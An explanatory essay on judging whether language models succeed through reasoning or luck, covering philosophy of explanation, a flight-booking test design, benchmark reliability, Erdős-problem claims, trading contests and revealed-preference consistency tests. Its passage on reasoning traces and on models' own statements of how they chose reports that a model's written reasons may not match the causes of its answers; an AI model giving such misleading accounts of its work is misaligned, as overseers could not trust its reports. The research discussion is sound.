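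For the third experiment, the paper's table gives averages of 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, but the statistical tests in the text imply that the average without the name was about 4.3. Either way the name had no significant effect, though the table makes the role of causal wording look weaker than the tests do. The numbers may not carry over to AI, since Giffin and colleagues caution that they used a narrow set of stories, all about odd human behaviour. Still, the results give a reason to be suspicious when "it is rational" or "it is pattern-matching" feels like an answer, because the feeling may come from assuming that a cause exists rather than from knowing what it is.

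### Four tests of an explanation

The complaints about dormitive virtue and emergence suggest four tests for an explanation of a model's success:

1. Something other than the success supports it.
2. It rules out some of the things that the model might have done.
3. It predicts something about new cases.
4. It implies what would change if a particular factor changed.

We ask for independent support to avoid circularity. If our only reason to call a model rational is that it got the answer right, we learn nothing new about the answer by calling the model rational. Footprints in snow can be the only evidence that someone walked past, and the walker still explains them, because we know independently that boots leave such prints. We have no comparable knowledge of what leads language models to right answers, so we need more evidence about the model itself.

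Cummins gives an example of such evidence. One machine multiplies by the method children learn at school, and another by repeated addition. Both give correct products, so the products can't show which method a machine uses. But the adding machine takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the other takes about the same time for both. The timing therefore supports one explanation of a machine's success over the other. It isn't conclusive because, as Cummins notes, someone could build a machine that fakes the delays.

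The requirement that an explanation rule something out follows from the arithmetic of likelihood ratios. On any hypothesis, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1. So if R is that the model reasons and M is some rival,

P(success | R) > P(success | M) implies P(failure | R) < P(failure | M).

Anyone who counts a model's success as evidence that it reasons must therefore accept that failure would have been evidence that it doesn't. If they would have called the model rational either way, its success doesn't support their claim. "Ruling out" here includes making something improbable. Smoking two packs a day for 40 years does not make lung cancer probable, but it can still explain a case of lung cancer. That explanation would be doubtful if smokers and non-smokers got the disease equally often.

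Prediction was central to the first influential modern theory of explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel held that an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected from general laws and particular conditions. An infant has Down's syndrome, for example, because its cells have three copies of chromosome 21 and every infant with three copies has the syndrome. An explanation of this form also applies to new infants. Demanding new predictions also protects us against stories made up to fit a known result.

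Successful prediction is not enough for an explanation, though. Cummins points out that sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them. An explanation also doesn't need to make exact predictions. We understand why a falling leaf swirls, but nobody can predict its exact path. So an account of a model's success doesn't have to predict its next answer word for word, but it should predict something, such as which changes to a problem will make the model do worse.

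The fourth test is needed because of well-known counterexamples to Hempel. A rapidly falling barometer, together with the law that such a fall means a storm is approaching, leads us to expect a storm but doesn't explain it. No man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and Butch is a man who takes them, but the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward handles both cases by requiring an explanation to show how the result would differ if someone intervened to change the factor it cites. Holding the barometer's needle still wouldn't stop the storm, and Butch still wouldn't become pregnant if he gave up the pills. Similarly, when a prompt includes "think carefully" and the model answers correctly, the instruction explains nothing if the model would have done equally well without it.

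By these standards, the student's answer about opium explains very little. It implies that Laura would have stayed awake longer without the opium, but it doesn't identify which part of the opium matters. The morphine account implies that opium would lose much of its effect if a chemist removed the morphine or another drug blocked the receptors. The tests are for claims about what causes a system's behaviour and may not suit every kind of explanation Taylor allows, such as those in metaphysics.

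### "Rational" and "only pattern-matching" face the same tests

Without further detail, "the model succeeded because it is rational" does badly on every test. The only evidence for it is the success it is supposed to explain. If the model had failed, a defender could have blamed a lapse in performance. Nobody can use the explanation to predict which problems the model will solve next or what change would make it fail.

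"It is only pattern-matching" explains just as little. The sceptic can attribute any success to a similar pattern in the training data and any failure to the lack of one. Since the training data contain trillions of words, almost any problem resembles something in them. The claim becomes an explanation when the sceptic names the feature that the model relies on, such as the short distance in the car-wash question, and predicts errors where that feature suggests the wrong answer. Researchers can then test the prediction by altering familiar problems.

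A sceptic who says a model is "only pattern-matching" also has to justify the word "only". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that many philosophers in the empiricist tradition of David Hume have thought that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of rational decisions. If so, a model could match patterns and still be rational. Millière and Buckner suggest first testing a more definite sceptical hypothesis, that a model simply retrieves stored answers as Block's look-up machine does. This hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn. It is also easier to refute than "only pattern-matching", because it predicts that the model will fail on any question whose answer it hasn't stored.

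"It only predicts the next word" has a different weakness. It is true of how a model produces text but explains very little about which text it produces. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argues that it gives us no clear way to answer straightforward questions about a model's output. The article quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve "previously unseen reasoning problems". So the description fits a model that solves new problems as well as one that fails to. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes the same point about its own results. The pattern it found in models' answers depended on how the researchers elicited them and differed between three models with different training. Knowing that all three predict tokens would not have led anyone to expect this.

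Some people go further and commit the redescription fallacy, concluding that a system which predicts words cannot reason. Millière and Buckner compare this to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The inference is valid only if there is evidence that a system of that description can't have the ability in question. Sometimes there is. We can work out from the hammers and strings that a piano can't make a single note swell after the pianist has struck it, because a struck string loses energy and nothing replaces it. A sceptic about language models would similarly need to show that next-token prediction prevents the model from doing something that reasoning requires.

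### Programs with flattering names

Computer scientists have had a version of this problem for at least fifty years. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage that appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, including himself. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented part of understanding.

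*Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second symbol G1073, the program records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which is much less impressive. The program works exactly as before, so whatever the old name seemed to add came from the reader. According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper, he admitted to making the mistakes he ridicules in it.

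The same test, replacing "rational" with a meaningless name such as G0034, works on explanations of a model's success. "It booked the right flight because it has G0034" is useless, and anyone to whom "because it is rational" seems better should be able to say what the word adds. "It has G0034, which reads the fares and changes its choice when they change" is still informative, despite the meaningless name. A sceptic who attributes the success to "pattern-matching" should likewise be able to name the pattern.

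In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues cite McDermott in objecting to the newer names "thinking" and "reasoning traces", which many researchers use for the intermediate text that reasoning models write. They accept that writing this text improves models' answers, but deny that we may assume it states the reasons for those answers. A person's "aha" may mark a sudden insight, but they argue that a model's "aha" only adds one token to its context.

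They tested the assumption by training models to solve mazes from examples that contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program had explored it, and the correct path. For some models, they replaced each record with one from a different maze. These models did as well as or better than those trained on correct records. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the text rather than from its meaning. In another experiment, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long record for a maze with no walls and still failed to solve it.

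Mazes are a narrow task, and a record of a search program's steps is not much like an argument in English. But the group found something similar when they trained existing language models to answer questions. Models that learned from incorrect intermediate steps and correct answers did better than models that learned from correct steps. These results show that intermediate text can help without being a sound argument for the answer. They don't show that it never is one, and Kambhampati and colleagues say that such text may sometimes have a meaning people can interpret. How far a model's written reasons match the causes of its answers has to be tested separately.

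Their own proposal is to think of intermediate text as a "prompt augmentation", meaning an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more probable. By itself this is another dormitive virtue, since it amounts to saying that the text helps because it is the kind of text that helps. They also suggest that the text may bring a problem closer to those the model met in training, which is a real hypothesis because someone could measure whether it does. They describe the whole proposal as speculative.

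### Booking the cheaper flight

Suppose a traveller asks a model to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the booking page shows two. Flight A costs £90, takes four hours and comes first on the page. Flight B costs £140 and takes two and a half hours. The model books A.

"It booked A because it is rational" explains the booking only if we say what the model's goal was, what information it had, and how its choice would change if the facts did. The goal is to do what the traveller asked, which here means spending as little as possible. The information is the two fares and any extra charges, which the model has read. If the fares, the charges or the request changed, and the model read the change, it would choose whichever flight then served the request.

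The original booking fits this explanation and several others. The model may take whichever flight comes first, or whichever has the lowest printed fare, or it may add up the total cost of each flight and always take the lower. Any of these would make it choose A. We can tell them apart by making small changes to the case.

| Change to the original case | Does what the traveller asks | Takes the first flight | Takes the lowest printed fare | Takes the lowest total cost |
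|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two fares swap | B | A | B | B |
| The page shows B first | A | B | A | A |
| A adds £60 for the traveller's suitcase | B | A | A | B |
| The traveller asks for the shortest flight | B | A | A | A |

A model that chose at random would match the first explanation in all four rows one time in 16, so an examiner should repeat each case. If the examiner runs each case five times, such a model would match the first explanation in all 20 choices less than once in a million attempts.

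A very short program could add up costs and pick the lower total. It would be responding to the fact that makes A the better choice, so within this one task it would be doing something right for the right reason. But most people who call a model rational also expect it to choose differently when the traveller cares about something else, and the last row tests that expectation.

If the model reads the swapped fares and keeps booking A, it isn't rational in this sense. If it goes wrong only over the suitcase charge, the examiner can ask it for the total cost of each flight. A wrong total would suggest that it missed the charge or added badly, while a right total would suggest that it had the information and didn't use it, as happened with many of the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues wrote. A defender could then make the narrower claim that the model responds to fares but not to extra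 charges, which is a good explanation as long as it passes new tests of its own. But the defender can't answer every failure with a new goal, such as a secret liking for airline A, because that leads back to the utility function that fits any behaviour.

Support could also come from evidence other than the bookings, such as a log showing that the model opened the page about luggage charges before it chose. That would be a reason to think it had the information. The model's own statement that it compared the costs would be weaker evidence, because it might have written the same thing if it had just taken the first flight.

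As with Lois and the fish, a bad result may only reflect missing information. If the airline cut the price of B to £80 after the model had read the page, the model could still rationally book A. The computer scientist John McCarthy used a similar case in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). People say that a cash machine thinks they don't have enough money because it doesn't yet know about the deposit they made that morning. Refusing the withdrawal is then a sensible response to the balance on its records, even though that balance is out of date.

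## Success records and luck

An examiner who runs each flight-booking case five times is guarding against luck, which can mean two things. In the statistical sense, a success is lucky if a process with no skill produced it, as when someone guesses an exam answer. In the epistemic sense, a true belief is lucky if the believer could easily have ended up wrong, given how they formed it. A model that gets 60% of four-option questions right does much better than the 25% expected from guessing, so over a long exam its record isn't luck in the statistical sense. But any one of its right answers is still lucky in the epistemic sense, because the model could easily have got it wrong.

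### Two accounts of epistemic luck

The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares believing to archery in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is accurate if it hits the target and skilful if it shows the archer's competence. Sosa calls it apt if it is accurate because it is skilful. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and skilful, but it hit the target because of the second gust, so it isn't apt. On Sosa's view, a belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's competence.

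A model has this kind of luck when two errors cancel out. A model that usually adds well might overstate a fare by £10, understate the luggage charge by £10 and report the right total. Its score would be the same if it had made neither error, so an examiner applying Sosa's standard needs evidence about how the model reached that answer.

Duncan Pritchard's safety condition, from *Epistemic Luck* (2005), is easier to test. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so an examiner can see what else a model could easily have answered by asking the question again. Sonar answered the car-wash question correctly the first time and wrongly the next ten times, so its first answer was unsafe. Some settings make a model give the same answer every time, and the examiner then has to change the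 question slightly instead.

In Pritchard's later work, a belief is unsafe if the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. A lucky guess that a mathematical theorem is true is therefore unsafe, even though the theorem could not have been false.

### How selection produces perfect records

Suppose 1,024 systems each guess the outcomes of ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin. Each has a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right, so on average one system will have a perfect record. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the public sees only that system's record, luck will seem an almost impossible explanation. Yet on the next ten events, the same system will get about five right on average.

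One company can produce the same effect by trying 1,024 versions of its instructions to a single model and publishing the best result. So readers need to know how many attempts there were, how the others turned out, and whether the record's publishers chose it after seeing the results. If N records were candidates for publication, and each had a probability p of arising by chance, the probability that chance produced at least one of them is at most N × p. For some records, this is tiny even when N is large. If a million guessers each answer 20 four-option questions, the chance that any of them gets all 20 right is about one in a million.

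The calculation is accurate only if p is, and a coin toss is often the wrong baseline. If nine out of ten events turn out "no", a system that always answers "no" has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. The events may also depend on one another. Technology companies' shares tend to rise and fall together, so a system that guesses that ten of them will rise this week could be right about all ten nearly half the time.

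### Right once and right every time

If a system is right with probability p on each independent try, the probability that it is right at least once in k tries, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that it is right every time, called pass^k, is p^k. At 50% per try, ten tries give a pass@k of 99.9% and a pass^k of 0.1%. Pass@k is useful when right answers are easy to identify, as when a program tests computer code. A traveller who relies on a model to book flights needs pass^k, because every booking has to be right.

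Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

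The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that four of the six runs of each question, drawn at random, would all be correct for all four questions in a family. This requires 16 correct answers, and the same five models averaged 86%. If a model gets one run of one question wrong and everything else right, its score for that family falls to a third, because a draw of four runs out of six excludes the wrong one only a third of the time.

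Still, 86% is much higher than we would expect from the single-try scores if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong. The third column below shows what each model would then have scored, which is its single-try accuracy raised to the power of 16.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right if errors were independent | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
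| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |

The models scored higher than the figures in the third column because their errors were concentrated on the same few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and with four tries at the same question, its chance of at least one success rose only to 97.9%. When it got a question wrong, it nearly always kept getting it wrong, so these failures weren't bad luck. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score to questions that a model failed all six times, and half to questions on which its answers varied.

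A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the same family, but different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers and the other three questions together accounted for 11, so something about it led the models to answer wrongly.

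Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That conclusion seems too generous, because a model passes this test if just one of its 16 answers is right. It could misread the same picture every time and still pass. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would pass 99.998% of the time. The at-least-once score also hides real improvements. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its at-least-once score stayed at 100%.

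These percentages don't estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had already answered wrongly. Most of the 18 models they then tested were newer than that panel. There is also no human figure comparable to the 86%. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once, and none tried the variants.

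### How many Erdős problems has AI solved?

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists online. AI companies have announced solutions to many of these problems, often without saying how many others they tried. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that with much of the public evidence "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI did acknowledge that the company had tried other major problems and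 failed, in a remark Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

A few groups have published their failures. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's list marked as open in December 2025. Aletheia includes its own checker, which passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to give a clear verdict on 200 of these:

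- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one.
- 13 answered the intended question. Eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new.

The success rate can therefore truthfully be given as 31.5%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on whether one counts technically correct answers among the 200, meaningful answers among the 700, or new answers among the 700. The figures also show why a correct answer can be lucky in Pritchard's sense. More than two-thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's own checker and received a clear verdict were flawed, so anyone who believed one of them because it passed could easily have been wrong.

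Other attempts from around that time had similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports success rates of 1% to 2% in a database of attempts by various models. Tao praised the project for helping to correct the bias against reporting failures. Even those rates may be too high, because on the database's site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model produced a claimed solution.

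In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems before running the models. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the others resolved none. Comparing this with Aletheia's 1.9% is risky because many problems on Aletheia's longer list were obscure and easy.

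Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with varying budgets and settings, which raised the number of conjectures it had resolved at least once to five. It resolved one of them in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four. If it had only a 50% chance of resolving the first on each attempt, it would succeed six times out of six once in 64 times, so that success looks repeatable. It resolved two others in one attempt out of three each, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures. The five resolutions took over $220,000 of computing in total, although the successful run on one of them cost only $47.

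A checked proof isn't a fluke just because the system that produced it has a low success rate. Random text has practically no chance of being a valid proof of a hard conjecture, and human mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try. Selective reporting misleads people about how likely the system is to solve the next problem, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. When several systems make the attempt, their combined results can also overstate what any one of them can do. Tao reports that in a controlled test of four systems on ten unpublished research problems, seven problems received at least one passing solution, but some or all of the systems may have solved fewer than seven on their own.

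OpenAI's October 2026 release did include the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so OpenAI wasn't generally picking the best of many runs on the same problem.

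### Trading contests

Luck is much harder to rule out in financial markets, where nobody can check a decision as they can check a proof and a bad decision often makes money. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a 17-day contest called Alpha Arena. Ross explains in *Zero alpha* that every few minutes each model received information about the market and its own holdings and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four lost about 40% to 60% of their money.

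One of the six models had to come first. If each had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least two would do so 89% of the time. Nof1 itself warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that "early successes may be the result of luck".

Seventeen days is too short to distinguish skill from luck. A trader's Sharpe ratio is their average gain above a safe investment divided by the typical size of the swings in that gain, and a ratio of 1 over a year is good. Over a shorter period, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the time but the swings shrink only with its square root, so over 17 days the ratio falls to √(17/365), or about 0.22. If gains follow a bell curve, this good trader beats the safe investment over 17 days about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill, so beating it gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in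 favour of skill. The good trader would need around four years for their average gain to stand two standard errors above zero, a common rule of thumb for ruling out chance.

By the same arithmetic, a small loss could be bad luck, but bad luck alone doesn't explain GPT-5's loss of around 60%. Losing that much in 17 days requires taking very large risks, so the result is some evidence about how GPT-5 handled risk, even if it is weak evidence about its ability to predict prices.

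In a second contest, HKU's business school in Hong Kong had models trade currencies in live markets, and Qwen again made the largest profit, 9.9%. DeepSeek, the runner-up in Alpha Arena, lost 15.1%. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* names ten families of models in the contest. If all had been equally good, Qwen would have had about a one in ten chance of winning again. Its second win is therefore mild evidence of skill, and weaker still because we would probably have been just as impressed if DeepSeek had done well twice. HKU also found that the trading results did not fully match its earlier tests of the models' reasoning.

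### When a record rules out luck

A success record rules out statistical luck when chance would hardly ever produce it, even after allowing for every attempt that someone might have reported and for the best strategy that needs no skill. This is easiest to establish if the examiner chooses the problems in advance and publishes every result. The record rules out epistemic luck as well only if the system keeps succeeding on reruns and small variations, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on most of the families in *Humanity's First Exam*.

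Even when luck is an unlikely explanation, a success can come from memorisation. Aletheia found a correct counterexample to Erdős conjecture 397, and another team using different AI systems later found the same one. Two separate discoveries make luck less likely, but they also suggest a common source. Feng and colleagues report that the conjecture is a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied a published solution, but it could still have absorbed one in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

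Outside help can also make success reliable. In "Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology" (2012), Pritchard describes a man called Temp who reads a room's temperature from a broken thermometer. Its readings change at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches them. Temp's beliefs are safe, since he could not easily go wrong while the helper is there, but his own competence doesn't explain why they are true. Similarly, if software corrects a model's arithmetic, rerunning the combined system a thousand times would not show how well the model itself adds.

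A long record of correct answers does not reveal whether a system is relying on a surface cue that works on every question in the test, such as the length of the correct option.

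## Tests of whether choices and beliefs are consistent

An examiner can record how often a system is right only where somebody knows, or will soon know, the right answers. That excludes forecasts about 2028 and choices that are partly a matter of taste, but the examiner can still check whether the system's answers are consistent with one another. *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Andrews (2026), describes three such tests. Each relies on a theorem stating that a set of answers meets a certain condition if and only if an agent with well-defined beliefs or goals could have given all of them. A set that fails therefore contains a real conflict, while if a set passes, no further analysis of the same answers could show that they don't fit such an agent.

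### Betting against a forecaster

The test for beliefs comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election. If it believes this, it should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and for a matching ticket on the Republicans. Someone can then sell it both tickets for a total of $1.20. At most one party can win, so the seller pays out no more than $1 and keeps at least 20 cents whatever happens.

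A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it. De Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a forecaster's probabilities if and only if they are coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because any bet priced at coherent probabilities has an average gain of zero according to those same probabilities, and so does any combination of such bets. A combination that lost in every possible case would have an average gain below zero, so there can't be one.

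For the other direction, we can write each possible outcome as a list of 1s and 0s showing which events happen. Coherent probabilities are weighted averages of these lists. If the forecaster's numbers are not such an average, a flat surface separates them from all the lists, and its slope gives the stakes for a Dutch book. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per $1 ticket, which is 10 cents in the election example. A computer can calculate this profit before the election.

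Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a similar measure on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They asked each model, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of logically related events, and applied ten checks. One tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the correlation ranged from above 0.9 to almost zero depending on the check.

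A forecaster that knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the check on conditional probabilities. For example, it would give a 50% chance of rain, a 50% chance of wind if it rains, and a 50% chance of both, but the first two answers imply a 25% chance of both. Results on that check were among the best predictors of accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked a model extra related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the conflicts. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program targeted, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts, it became more consistent, although it had not been trained for consistency. Improving accuracy seems more likely to improve consistency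 than the other way round, as one would expect, since there are many more ways to be consistent than to be right.

### Spending a budget

The consistency condition for choices is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they like the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less than they spent, they must like the first more, because they could have bought the other and spent the change on more goods. Under GARP, someone whose choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that they like bundle X at least as much as bundle Y must never buy Y when X costs less than they are spending.

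Suppose a system has 100 points to spend on goods A and B. In the first round A costs 0.5 points and B costs 1, and the system buys 40 of A and 80 of B. In the second round the prices swap, and it buys 80 of A and 40 of B.

| Bundle | Cost in round 1 (A 0.5, B 1) | Cost in round 2 (A 1, B 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of A and 80 of B | 100, bought | 80 |
| 80 of A and 40 of B | 80 | 100, bought |

In each round, the system spent 100 points when the bundle it bought in the other round would have cost only 80. Its first choice implies that it prefers 40 of A and 80 of B to the other bundle, and its second implies the opposite, so its choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

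Economists measure how serious a violation is with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They count a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of the budget, and lower e from 1 until no violation remains. Here that happens at 0.8, so the index is 0.8. Roughly speaking, the system may have wasted up to a fifth of its points. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1. Choices that violate it can also score 1 when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the examiner draws the prices at random and the system spends all its points.

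Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they all fit a single utility function that rises with the quantity of each good. The function may depend only on those quantities, because otherwise the claim would be trivial.

A very short program can satisfy GARP by always spending half its points on each good. In the example, it would buy 100 of A and 50 of B, then 50 of A and 100 of B. Each bundle costs 125 points at the other round's prices, so it was over budget when the program chose the other one. The program would pass at any other prices too, because spending half on each good maximizes the product of the two quantities, and that product is a utility function.

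### GPT-3.5 as a shopper

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices differed from round to round. In one version the goods were risky assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. In the other versions they were money now and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times. They also recruited 347 people in the United States, some of whom did the same task while others did one of two variations.

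Such a test is worthless if almost any choices would pass. For instance, if the examiner changed the number of points but not the relative prices, nobody could violate GARP. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated choosers who picked at random within their budgets, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. GPT-3.5 had no violations in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the goods, and its average index was higher than people's in all four versions.

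| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The last two columns show the variations. The original questions stated how many units one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead stated how many points one unit cost, the index for GPT-3.5 fell sharply, although the options were the same. It also fell when they listed 11 affordable bundles and asked for the best one. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. With the reworded prices, when GPT-3.5 divided money between itself and a stranger, it even tended to give more to whichever was more expensive to pay.

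Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on phrases common in text about dividing things. "50-50 split" might have led it to choose near the middle when the prices looked unfamiliar, and "all or nothing" to choose the first or last option on a list. This can't fully explain the reworded results, because a model that always split its points exactly in half would have scored 1, so GPT-3.5 must often have done something else.

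The high scores may also have a simple explanation. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to GPT-3.5's original choices. According to their estimates, when one good was half the price of the other, GPT-3.5 put about two points on the cheaper good for every point on the more expensive one. A model would produce this split if it divided its points in proportion to the two numbers in the question. That rule also satisfies GARP at any prices, because it maximises the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. The estimates are averages and don't show that GPT-3.5 followed the rule. But a system could have earned those scores without considering how much anyone valued meat and tomatoes, or today's money and next month's.

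A utility maximiser is therefore about 1,000 times as likely as a random chooser to get a perfect score on this test. However, a maximiser with considered preferences is no more likely to get one than a chooser that follows a one-line rule. Andrews also notes that GPT-3.5 was tested with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that a richer test might be harder to pass.

### Do models have stable preferences?

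In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a much wider range of options. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome each model preferred. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes they sampled. Random preferences would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circular. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

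Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting what the model would choose in new cases. They built "ladders" out of 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes by adding three worse and three better versions of each. A ladder about a generator, for instance, would vary its quality from poor to excellent. They had 16 model set-ups compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same alternative.

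On average, the models met this standard for 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and an alternative. Yet when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions from the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97% of the time. So the models could usually tell which version was better, but their choices between the versions and an alternative weren't always consistent with that ranking.

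The 59.5% score understates how consistent the models were, because one reversal anywhere on a seven-step ladder counts as a failure. If reversals occurred independently, a reversal rate of about 8% per step would produce that score. The measure can also overstate consistency, because a model that makes the same choice at every step passes. That is reasonable if the alternative is far better or far worse than anything on the ladder, but a model that ignored the ladder would also pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of comparisons with a clear trend, 58%.

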